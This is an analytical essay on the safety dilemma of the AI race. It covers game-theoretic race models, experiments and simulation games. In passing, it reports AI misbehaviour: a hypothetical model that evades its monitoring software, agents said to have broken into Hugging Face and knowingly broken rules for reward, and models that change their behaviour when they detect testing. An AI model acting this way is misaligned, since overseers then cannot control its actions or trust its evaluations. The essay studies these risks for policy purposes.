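# Do AI Developers and Governments Understand the Safety Dilemma of the AI Race?

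## What the dilemma is and what would count as understanding it

Companies and governments are competing to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and caution takes time. A developer that slows down to make its systems safe may fall behind rivals that don't, but hurrying makes it more likely that nobody will control the result. This is the safety dilemma of the AI race. It mainly concerns the governments of the United States, China and Russia, and the frontier developers, which are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. How well these actors understand the dilemma affects what anyone can do about it, because an actor that has never encountered the argument needs information, while one that accepts it but fears stopping alone needs assurance about its rivals.

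Suppose a company has just trained a model. In trials the model sometimes evades the software that monitors it, and the safety staff want six more months of testing to find out why. A rival will release a comparable model next month. If the company waits, it loses customers, investors and perhaps staff, and the rival's model reaches the public anyway, so the delay may protect nobody. If it releases, it puts out a system its own engineers cannot predict and gives the rival a reason to shorten its tests too. Two states competing for military power face the same kind of choice.

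Six months is long by industry standards. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, noted that companies report days or weeks of external testing before release, whereas two years earlier some had held models back for many months. He accepted that practice had made testing faster but doubted that this explained the whole change, since companies were still releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

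### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Precise definitions of AGI vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AGI to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, while *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires it to match them in every cognitive domain. A chief executive who announces that AGI is near and a minister who doubts it may therefore expect the same capabilities from AI and disagree only about what counts as AGI.

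In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the research better. If the loop runs fast, a lead of a few months could grow into a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for superiority great enough to allow complete world domination. That prospect makes coming first more valuable, while the speed of the loop leaves less time to notice and repair faults. Rendall and colleagues see early stages of the loop in the coding agents that AI engineers already use, but they also cite critics, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who argue against the idea of a runaway loop.

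Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment on which more than 100 independent experts advised, uses a similar definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency planning, adopts the report's wording, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared definitions from AI, aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity and found that some require only a loss of reliable oversight, while others require that no clear path back exists. A government document that mentions loss of control may therefore mean a drone that ignores a recall order or a system that no state could ever shut down, so the reader has to check which meaning is intended.

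The 2026 assessment came out in February. According to Computer Weekly's summary, its experts held that AI systems could not yet cause such scenarios and that the evidence did not show when they might. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was not loss of control in the strict sense, but Rendall and colleagues cite reports of it as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

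Haste matters because of how engineers build these systems. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, they reward a model for doing what they want rather than writing its goals into it line by line. This shapes what the model does, but why it does it remains largely unknown. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and then lead to different behaviour afterwards. Getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend is called the alignment problem. Frontier models can also often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. So the company in the example cannot just run through a checklist for six months. It needs to do research, and nobody knows how long that will take, which makes stopping early more tempting.

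### Rivals, users and accidents

The safety dilemma resembles the security dilemma, an older idea from the study of war. Jervis (1978) observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy threatened any state with a coast, overseas trade or colonies, whatever the British intended. The other states then have reason to arm in turn, because the danger to each side is the other side's strength.

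In the safety dilemma, part of the danger comes from the technology each side is building. Winning the naval race would have made Britain safer, but a state gains nothing by winning a race to a superintelligence it cannot control. If its rival loses control instead, the state may still suffer the consequences. Rendall and colleagues conclude that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control, which gives each a reason to share its safety methods with the others. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

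The two dilemmas can operate together, since much of the motive for haste is fear of a rival's strength, but they can also point to different policies. In the same 2025 collection as Brundage, the political scientist Sarah Kreps applies Jervis to AI and argues that the worst danger is a long, murky period in which states misjudge one another's capabilities. If she is right, fast progress that rivals can observe might be safer than slow progress hidden from them. Her argument is a serious answer to the security dilemma but a weaker one to the safety dilemma, because she treats failures of the AI systems themselves mainly as errors that shared procedures could manage, rather than as a question of who controls the system.

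Misuse is also distinct from the safety dilemma, because the system does what its user wants and the danger comes from the user. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists malicious use and loss of control under separate headings. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate takeover by misaligned AGI from misuse and from preventive war, and add that rejecting one of these dangers gives a reader little reason to reject the others. A government can worry a great deal about terrorists designing pathogens with AI, and restrict who may use a model, without having any view on the safety dilemma.

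### Danzig's roulette and the triple risk

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, set out much of the dilemma as it applies to military technology in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He accepted the reasons American forces seek superiority but denied that superiority amounts to security, because deterring people who intend harm does not prevent accidents. He argued that new technologies spread soon after they are invented, often to states that care less about safety and spend less on it, so pursuing superiority should raise the risk of accidents. AI systems or pathogens that others release by accident "could become as much our problem as theirs", so he wanted the United States to help its opponents keep control of their own technology.

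Danzig doubted the usual official reassurance that a human will stay "in the loop" of any important decision; he judged the benefit small and declining. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), he gave error the same weight as malevolence. But he uses "loss of control" in a broader and less severe sense than the present debate does. It includes accidents, sabotage and unforeseen interactions across several technologies, and much of his advice is about recovering afterwards, which the strict definition almost rules out. The report shows that a version of the argument was available to the American defence establishment eight years ago, but not whether the people who now make policy understood it.

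Rendall and colleagues carry the argument over to superintelligence. A race between the United States and China, they write, would bring three risks:

- **A rival may overtake.** At most one side can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States.
- **War may follow.** A race would speed the automation of warfare and unsettle the balance of power, because nobody can count AI capability as one counts missiles. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead may also take greater risks to prevent it.
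- **Everyone may lose control.** A race leaves less time for research on alignment, draws money and staff away from it, encourages secrecy and makes joint safety work harder. The least cautious developer may settle the outcome for all.

Past arms races carried the risks of falling behind and of war, which strategists know well. An official can therefore speak sincerely and at length about the dangers of an AI race without mentioning loss of control. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, a dispute that depends on evidence from Chinese documents and conduct.

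### Four tests of understanding

To say that a company or government understands the dilemma is to say that the people who make its decisions understand it. A perceptive memo by a junior analyst counts for little if it never reached them. Four tests help to assess their understanding from what they say and do. The example sentences in the table are invented.

| Test: the actor … | A sentence that passes | A sentence that fails |
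|---|---|---|
| 1. names loss of control | "A future system may act against our instructions, and we may have no way to stop it." | "Terrorists may use AI to build weapons." |
| 2. says that racing raises it | "The harder we all compete, the less time anyone has to learn whether these systems will obey." | "AI could escape human control, so we must build it before anyone else does." |
| 3. counts its own haste as a cause and a rival's accident as its own danger | "If we skip tests to stay ahead, we may cause the disaster, and if they cause it, we shall suffer too." | "Our rival's recklessness threatens the world, so we must keep our lead." |
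| 4. accepts a cost because of this | "We will hold the model back for six months to finish the tests, and we expect to lose customers." | "Safety is our highest priority, and we will go on leading the world." |

The speaker of the failing sentence in the second row knows about loss of control and treats speed as the remedy. Readers cannot tell from the sentence alone whether this is a slogan or a considered position backed by arguments. The speaker in the third row sees the danger in racing but attributes all of it to other countries.

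The first three tests measure understanding, while the fourth measures whether that understanding changes conduct, so a person can pass the first three and fail the fourth without contradiction. Passing the fourth requires making a sacrifice, since promising one is not enough. The reason for the sacrifice also matters, because a company that postpones a release for lack of chips reveals nothing about its beliefs.

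Actors do not always pass the tests in order. A 2019 CNAS essay in *Foreign Affairs* argued that talk of a race would push every country to deploy unsafe AI, and that countries eager to win endanger themselves as much as their opponents. That comes close to passing the third test. But the essay also dismissed fear of a robot uprising and said the real threat came from humans, so on loss of control in the strict sense, it fails the first test.

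### Why racing does not prove ignorance

An actor can understand the dilemma and still race. Jervis explains why with Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt, in which every hunter would rather share a stag than catch a rabbit alone, but the stag escapes if anyone leaves his post. A hunter who suspects that another will leave has reason to leave first, so the hunters may all know that they want the same thing and still fail to get it. Researchers have used formal models of AI races to work out when this happens. Haste alone does not show which state of mind an actor is in, because at least four can lead to it.

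An actor may not know of the risk. Its internal papers would then not mention it, and the options it considers would not include restraint. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 on railway building near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covers the cases in which only Britain builds, only Russia builds, and both build, but not the case in which neither does. A strategy paper on AI that compares only winning with losing has the same gap. One such gap is weak evidence of ignorance, since an official may leave out an option that he has considered and thinks hopeless. A change of course after a briefing on the risk would be stronger evidence.

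Another actor may know the argument and reject it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, but recommends that governments monitor the abilities that would make them possible. An actor may also accept that the risk is real but deny that racing adds to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, fairly present the argument that alignment researchers need powerful systems to study and that capable AI may itself do alignment research, so a slower race would also slow safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety. An actor that rejects the argument should be able to give reasons, and should give the same ones in private as in public and say what evidence would change its mind. Ridiculing the argument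 as science fiction does not show that an actor has weighed it.

An actor may instead accept the argument but feel unable to stop alone. Jervis argues that the security dilemma is driven above all by fear of exploitation, the fear of holding back while the other side does not. When Americans debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought their country could safely let the Soviet Union move ahead for a time, while advocates thought this would almost certainly lead to catastrophe. People who agree about the weapon can therefore disagree about how dangerous it is to wait. An actor in this position should offer to slow down if others do, fund ways of checking that they have, support binding rules that apply to itself, and actually slow down when its rivals do.

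Finally, an actor may accept the argument and gamble. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. Strong evidence of such a gamble would be that an actor privately estimated the risk as high but refused a workable offer of joint restraint. Without such an offer, the gambler looks much like an actor who feels trapped, since both express alarm and keep racing. Credible offers have been rare, so outsiders will often be unable to tell the two apart.

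### What people say and what they give up

Public statements are poor evidence for choosing among these explanations. Speakers adapt what they say to their audience, so a minister who tells a foreign summit that AI needs caution may tell a domestic one that the country must win. Speakers can also have financial reasons to promote the race or to warn about AI. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying behind the story of a race with China comes from the technology industry, which gains from lighter regulation. A chief executive who warns of superintelligence is also telling investors that his product is powerful. Translation adds ambiguity, because the Chinese word *anquan* and the Russian word *bezopasnost* each cover both safety and security. A phrase translated as "AI safety" may refer to hackers, censorship or national defence.

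Acts that give up something of value, which students of strategy call costly signals, reveal more than statements do. A company that withholds a finished model loses revenue. A state that shares safety research with a rival gives up some secrecy, which Rendall and colleagues count as a signal of cooperative intent, though a weak one if the research would not have helped in the race anyway. Mandates and budgets reveal more than statements but less than sacrifices. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reports that the remit of South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control, whereas the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological, chemical and similar weapons. This contrast indicates where each government put its staff, but not whether the Americans overlooked loss of control or considered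 it and ranked it lower.

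## Formal models of what an informed racer would do

Game theorists have tried to work out what a fully informed actor would do in an AI race. They assign each outcome a payoff, a number for how much a player values it, and look for the choice with the highest average payoff. Most of these models assume that the players know the danger. If such players race anyway, a real actor's haste is weaker evidence that it misunderstands the danger, and explaining the danger to governments and companies will not be enough to stop them.

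### A worked example

Suppose two states can each race towards advanced AI or go slowly. A catastrophe, such as loss of control, leaves both with 0, whoever causes it. Without a catastrophe, each gets 60 if both go slowly; otherwise the winner gets 100 and the loser 30. A state that races against a slow rival always wins, and if both race, each wins half the time. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

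Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% if both states go slowly, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Joint restraint is then worth 57 to each state (95% of 60). If only one races, it can expect 80 (80% of 100) and its slow rival 24 (80% of 30). If both race, a safe outcome is worth 65 on average, halfway between winning and losing, so each can expect 39 (60% of 65). Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, because 80 beats 57 and 39 beats 24. So both race and get 39, though both could have had 57 by going slowly, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both states make this choice knowing that catastrophe is eight times as likely when both race as when both go slowly.

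Higher risks change the game, as the table shows. The 5% risk under joint restraint stays the same throughout.

| Risk if one races, if both race | Value of a safe loss | Both slow | Lone racer | Its slow rival | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40% | 30 | 57 | 80 | 24 | 39 | Race (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 50%, 60% | 30 | 57 | 50 | 15 | 26 | Do what the rival does (trust dilemma) |
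| 50%, 80% | 30 | 57 | 50 | 15 | 13 | Go slowly |
| 50%, 80% | 5 | 57 | 50 | 2.5 | 10.5 | Do what the rival does (trust dilemma) |

With risks of 50% and 60%, a state should do what it expects its rival to do. Holding back has the higher payoff if the rival holds back (57 versus 50), and racing does if the rival races (26 versus 15). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after the parable that Jervis borrowed from Rousseau. Given these payoffs, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 61% likely to do the same.

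If the risk when both sides race rises to 80%, a state does best by going slowly, even if its rival is certain to race. A state that correctly judges the danger would therefore have reason to go slowly even without a treaty or trust in its rival. The 2026 paper *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* makes a similar argument, that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

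But that result depends on how bad the state thinks losing would be. Suppose its estimates of the danger stay the same, but it expects a victorious rival to dominate it and so values a safe loss at 5 instead of 30. Standing aside while the rival races is then worth only 2.5, compared with 10.5 for joining in, and the trust dilemma returns.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Researchers disagree about which of these games the real race resembles. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, makes the case for a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff A, while the other receives a smaller payoff B.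 If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has some chance x, less than half, of developing AGI. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents catastrophic risk.

A country that accelerates against a slow rival raises its chance of coming first from one half to 1 − x. It therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c, the loss from catastrophe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and if it is smaller, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the structure of a trust dilemma. If A is 100, B is 30 and x is 0.1, the gain is 28, so a catastrophe loss of 27 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a loss of 29 produces a trust dilemma.

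The title of the RAND report describes only one of its two results. Which result applies depends on A, B and c, which nobody has measured. The model does show that a country may race with full knowledge of the risk if it thinks the prize is large enough.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions behind the case for racing and reach the opposite conclusion. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. They argue that a rival who expected this might attack the data centres before the superintelligence was ready, and that the winner of the race might lose control of it. Even a winner that kept control, they add, would give a few people enough power to overturn their own democracy.

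Katzke and Futerman's most original argument is about control. To defeat every army and every other AI system, a superintelligence would have to improve extremely fast, because rivals could match gradual gains. But very fast improvement leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system, and methods that worked on weaker systems may stop working. They argue that anyone who believes in the decisive prize should also think loss of control more likely and more destructive than someone who doesn't, though they do not estimate how likely it is. On this view A and c rise together. The RAND model treats them as independent, a simplification that Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations.

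The two papers also differ over what states want. In Katzke and Futerman's account, states want safety from domination and have no wish to dominate, so winning adds little to what they would get from joint restraint. In the worked example, a safe win is worth 100 and the shared safe outcome 60. Suppose a safe win is also worth only 60, and the risks stay at the 20% and 40% that produced a prisoner's dilemma. A lone racer then expects 48, less than the 57 from joint restraint, while a state facing a racer still does better to race (27 against 24). This change alone turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, and the switch comes once a safe win is worth less than about 71. A strategy paper that aims at supremacy and one that aims at security may therefore imply different games even if both describe the dangers in the same words.

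Some models predict a race mainly because they leave catastrophe out of the players' payoffs. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each country's payoff is its own AI capability minus its rival's capability, which is weighted by the intensity of the rivalry, so pausing for safety always lowers a country's payoff if its rival continues. The paper defends this by arguing that defeat is an immediate threat and misalignment a future one. Some officials may think this way, but a model that omits catastrophe from the payoffs cannot show what an informed racer would do.

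*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a catastrophe that would strike both sides. Because the harm is shared, it cancels out when each side decides whether to move first, and fear of being second drives the decision. But a harm cancels out only if the decision does not affect it. If a state's own haste makes the catastrophe more likely, the state has to count the added risk, even if its rival would suffer equally.

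### Does a second racer add danger?

The RAND model makes a milder form of the same assumption. Its cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once its rival has accelerated, a country can therefore improve its chance of winning by accelerating too, without adding to the danger. Accelerating is then always better than standing aside, whereas in the worked example standing aside becomes the better choice when the joint risk reaches 80%.

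Suppose instead that the cost rises from c to a larger amount d when both accelerate. Joining a race already under way now pays only if the gain of 28 exceeds the extra cost, d − c. Three pairs of values show how much depends on this:

- If c is 40 and d is 60, the game is a trust dilemma. Accelerating alone costs more than it gains, but joining a racing rival adds only 20 to the cost.
- If c is 40 and d is 80, each country should keep to the baseline whatever the other does.
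- If c is 20 and d is 60, each should accelerate only if the other does not. This is the game of chicken, after the drivers who head for each other and wait for the other to swerve.

Abraham and colleagues regard the game of chicken as unrealistic for AGI, but in their model a second racer adds no danger, and they say the game would change if it did. A second racer probably does add danger, because two hurried projects give two chances of an accident and each pressures the other to hurry more. The exception would be a race in which the first system determines the outcome and its makers were already as reckless as they could be.

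In a game of Chicken, a state gains by convincing its rival that it will race regardless, because the rival should then give way. The state may play down the danger in official statements because it understands the danger and hopes that its rival does too.

### How much trust is enough

Katzke and Futerman argue that in a trust dilemma, a state doesn't need to be certain that its rival is holding back to justify doing the same. They claim that the confidence it needs falls as the gap in payoffs between joint restraint and joint racing widens. In their illustrative example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a chance of about 11% that the rival will hold back is enough to justify restraint.

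Another example in the same paper leads to the opposite conclusion. In it, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control. A state that wants to minimise the chance of the worst outcome will build. It would wait only if it put the chance of China building below 10%, which means more than 90% confidence in Chinese restraint. The example leaves out war and domestic tyranny, which would count against building, so Katzke and Futerman's full argument would require less confidence than that. But someone can accept that the race is a trust dilemma without knowing how much trust restraint requires.

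The confidence a state needs to hold back also depends on more than the gap between the two joint outcomes. In the worked example with risks of 50% and 60%, joint restraint is worth more than twice as much as joint racing, yet a state needs 61% confidence to hold back. This is because racing alone, at 50, is nearly as good as joint restraint, at 57, while being left behind is much worse than racing together. To lower the necessary confidence, an agreement has to reduce the gain from cheating or the harm of being cheated.

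It can also raise confidence directly by letting each side check on the other. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that other states could observe without learning many military secrets. They concede that checking would be harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use much less computing power.

Trust also depends on when AGI is expected to arrive. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to repeated rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, cooperation can last, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and joint restraint earns more in the meantime than joint acceleration. If AGI seems imminent, the threat no longer deters because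 there may be no later round in which to carry it out. A leader who expects AGI next year thus has less reason to trust a rival than one who expects it in 2050, even if the two leaders agree about the danger.

The RAND model assumes that both countries perceive the benefits and risks in the same way. Real governments may perceive them differently, and in a trust dilemma that difference alone can start a race. If Washington fears loss of control but thinks Beijing dismisses the risk, it will expect Beijing to race and will have reason to race too. Beijing may reason the same way about Washington. To avoid a race, each government must therefore understand the danger and believe that the other does too.

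### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the danger

The models so far offer only two speeds, but real developers decide how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of that choice from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a team that wins with safety 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

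A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between the two teams. At enmity 0 it does not care which team wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They do this for teams that know everyone's capability, only their own, or no one's.

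With µ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams raises the danger because it makes losing worse. Adding teams usually raises the danger too, but can lower it when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability.

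The effect of information is less obvious. Two teams that know nothing about their abilities each expect to win half the time. If one team reduces its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by only half a point, while each win it would have had anyway becomes a point more dangerous. At enmity 1 the gain and loss balance, so neither team has a reason to reduce safety.

When each team knows only its own strength, strong teams can be cautious and weak teams take more risks, but a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When everyone's strength is public, even a strong leader takes risks if the runner-up is close. Its safety level in equilibrium is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At enmity 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses safety 0.3. It knowingly accepts a 70% chance of disaster because a more cautious choice would let its rival overtake it.

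Every team in this model fully understands the danger, so the added risk comes from learning who is ahead and by how much. However, when skill differences and enmity are both small, public information can be safer than private information.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends heavily on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. They replaced this assumption with a probability of winning that grows with the lead, and called the rate of growth decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 5 and a 99% chance at 50. In their main simulation, public information was more dangerous only above a decisiveness of about 6. Below that, cutting corners adds too little to the chance of winning,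 and states that learn they are far apart compete less hard.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous as well, each side bears all of the slowdown from its own caution but controls only part of the risk, so both take less care.

This bears on Kreps's worry about a long, murky race in which states misjudge one another. More openness about capabilities should help if a small lead matters little, but it could make a close race more reckless if recursive self-improvement turns a lead of a few months into permanent dominance. These models don't cover openness about compliance with an agreement, because the rivals in them have made no agreement.

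Emery-Xu and colleagues support their account with episodes from the Cold War. The United States learned from the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 that it was in a close race, and sped up its own satellite programme. In the missile race, the Soviet Union exaggerated its strength, and the United States built missiles rapidly because it feared it was far behind. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. According to the model, such a wide gap should have made the race less intense, but by 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000. These cases illustrate the mechanism but don't really test it, and the number of missiles a state has is a poor measure of how much safety it has given up.

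### Why safer technology can invite more risk

Danzig wants rivals to share safety methods, as do Rendall and colleagues. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies a way this could backfire. It models two states that learn about a risky technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. The strongest version gives the best chance of winning and the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states.

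Safety research lowers the risk of each deployment, but it also makes states more willing to deploy, an effect Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. In one simulated race with low enmity, both states always used their strongest version if the risk per attempt was below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the state that was behind held back, and above 20% the leader held back too. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to stop holding back, which could raise the total chance of disaster over the race.

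The worked example shows the same effect. Suppose that two states face risks of 50% and 60% from racing, but trust each other enough to go slowly, which keeps the risk of catastrophe at 5%. Researchers then find a way to cut the risks of racing to 20% and 40%. Racing is now each state's best choice whatever its rival does, so both race, and the risk they face rises from 5% to 40%. The safety advance therefore leaves both states worse off, each with an expected payoff of 39 instead of 57.

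Safety research can still be worthwhile, because past a certain point further improvements always reduce the total risk in the model. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner because they would have deployed dangerous versions anyway. Sharing safety methods therefore looks most useful between states that are already racing hard. Where fear of an accident still holds states back, sharing is most in need of an accompanying agreement. The model may be too optimistic about superintelligence, because it assumes that states eventually master the technology completely and can then no longer cause a disaster, and nobody can promise that alignment will reach that point.

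Stafford and colleagues also ask whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one. If enmity is moderate, or the trailing state has little chance of winning, that state is cautious, and the danger rises when it catches up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reports the reverse for bitter rivals when the trailing state is still fairly capable. That state cuts corners on safety because it can't win any other way, and it becomes more careful once it draws level. A policy that keeps a determined rival just behind could therefore be more dangerous than letting it catch up.

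## Experiments, simulation games and surveys

Formal models show what players would do if they calculated perfectly, but real people may miscalculate, copy their rivals or care about things the payoffs leave out. Researchers have therefore also watched people play race games and asked officials and AI researchers what they expect.

### A race played for money

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, whose average age was 28 and 44% of whom were South African. Each participant played a company racing one rival for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI.

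In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe rival earned 2.4 units, and the rival earned 0.6. Each player earned 2 units if both chose Unsafe and 1 unit if both chose Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

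Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players had to pass a test on the rules, and their screens showed both players' progress and accumulated risk throughout.

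The table gives the average earnings of players who make the same choice in every round, calculated with Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas. It also gives the share of Unsafe choices that people actually made from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Lone Unsafe player | Its Safe rival | Both Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 64% |
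| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 56% |

At 10% risk, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player limited to these two strategies does best by matching the rival, so the game is a trust dilemma. At 60%, a player should choose Safe only if the rival is at least 68% likely to do so, whereas at 90% a 3% chance is enough. People nevertheless chose Unsafe equally often in the 60% and 90% groups.

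Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their willingness to take risks, measured by a separate gamble, would help explain their choices. Neither prediction held. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for age, nationality and other characteristics.

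### Copying a rival and catching up

The researchers then looked for other explanations, and the clearest was the rival's last move. In one regression, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. For example, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival would have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one.

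That figure may overstate how much people copied each other. Some pairs play aggressively throughout, which looks like copying even if neither player is reacting to the other. When Fernández Domingos and Han gave each pair its own baseline, a player who had just chosen Safe had only about one-third higher odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had played Unsafe. This effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

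The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development, the effect in the paper's title, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This effect was barely significant in one version of the full regression and not significant in the other. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates were in the opposite direction, with those ahead more likely to choose it again. The researchers devised all these analyses after their planned tests had failed, so the results need confirmation in a new sample.

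To explain the pattern, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players use one of four strategies. Two are always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe. The other two are copying the rival's previous move, starting with either Safe or Unsafe. Players tend to imitate those who earn more and sometimes switch strategies at random. When imitation is strong, always playing Unsafe prevails at a maximum risk of 10%, copying after an Unsafe start prevails at 60%, and copying after a Safe start prevails at 90%.

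With strong imitation, however, the model also predicts almost no Unsafe choices at 90%, whereas people made them 56% of the time. The model came closest to the data when imitation was weak and random switching was common. A model with that much randomness can match three averages even if people did not follow these four rules.

The experiment does show that people will choose a dangerous option when they know the odds, since the players had passed a test and could see their risk. The choice was not always reckless, because a single Unsafe move against a rival who always plays Safe is enough to win the whole prize instead of half. In a nine-round race, that move carries only a 10% risk even when the maximum risk is 90%. Careful calculation less easily explains why players were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%.

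Companies and states differ from these players in ways that could make them either more or less careful. They have far more to lose than a few pounds, and they have boards, lawyers and safety staff. But they also answer to investors or voters who may punish them for falling behind, and they can't know their exact risk, which the players saw on a screen. They can negotiate with rivals, while the players could only choose between two buttons.

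The biggest difference is that a setback in the experiment harmed only the player who had taken the risk, while the loser of the race was safe. At the highest risk, the model even favours staying slightly behind, because losing the race is safer than winning it. If a rival lost control of a superintelligence, coming second would offer no such protection. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people treat a rival's accident as a danger to themselves, which is part of the third test. It also cannot show how much risk people would have taken without a rival, because every player had one.

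### Crisis games

Role-playing games include the negotiation and politics that the experiment left out. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that grew out of a 2018 exercise, players represent states such as the United States and China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The three lead facilitators later described the lessons they drew from games between September 2020 and July 2024, while an independent party questioned them. Having watched many games, they are well placed to notice recurring patterns, but their recollections are a poor basis for estimating how often races break out. Every side also starts the game trying to build radically transformative AI, which means the setup already includes much of the race.

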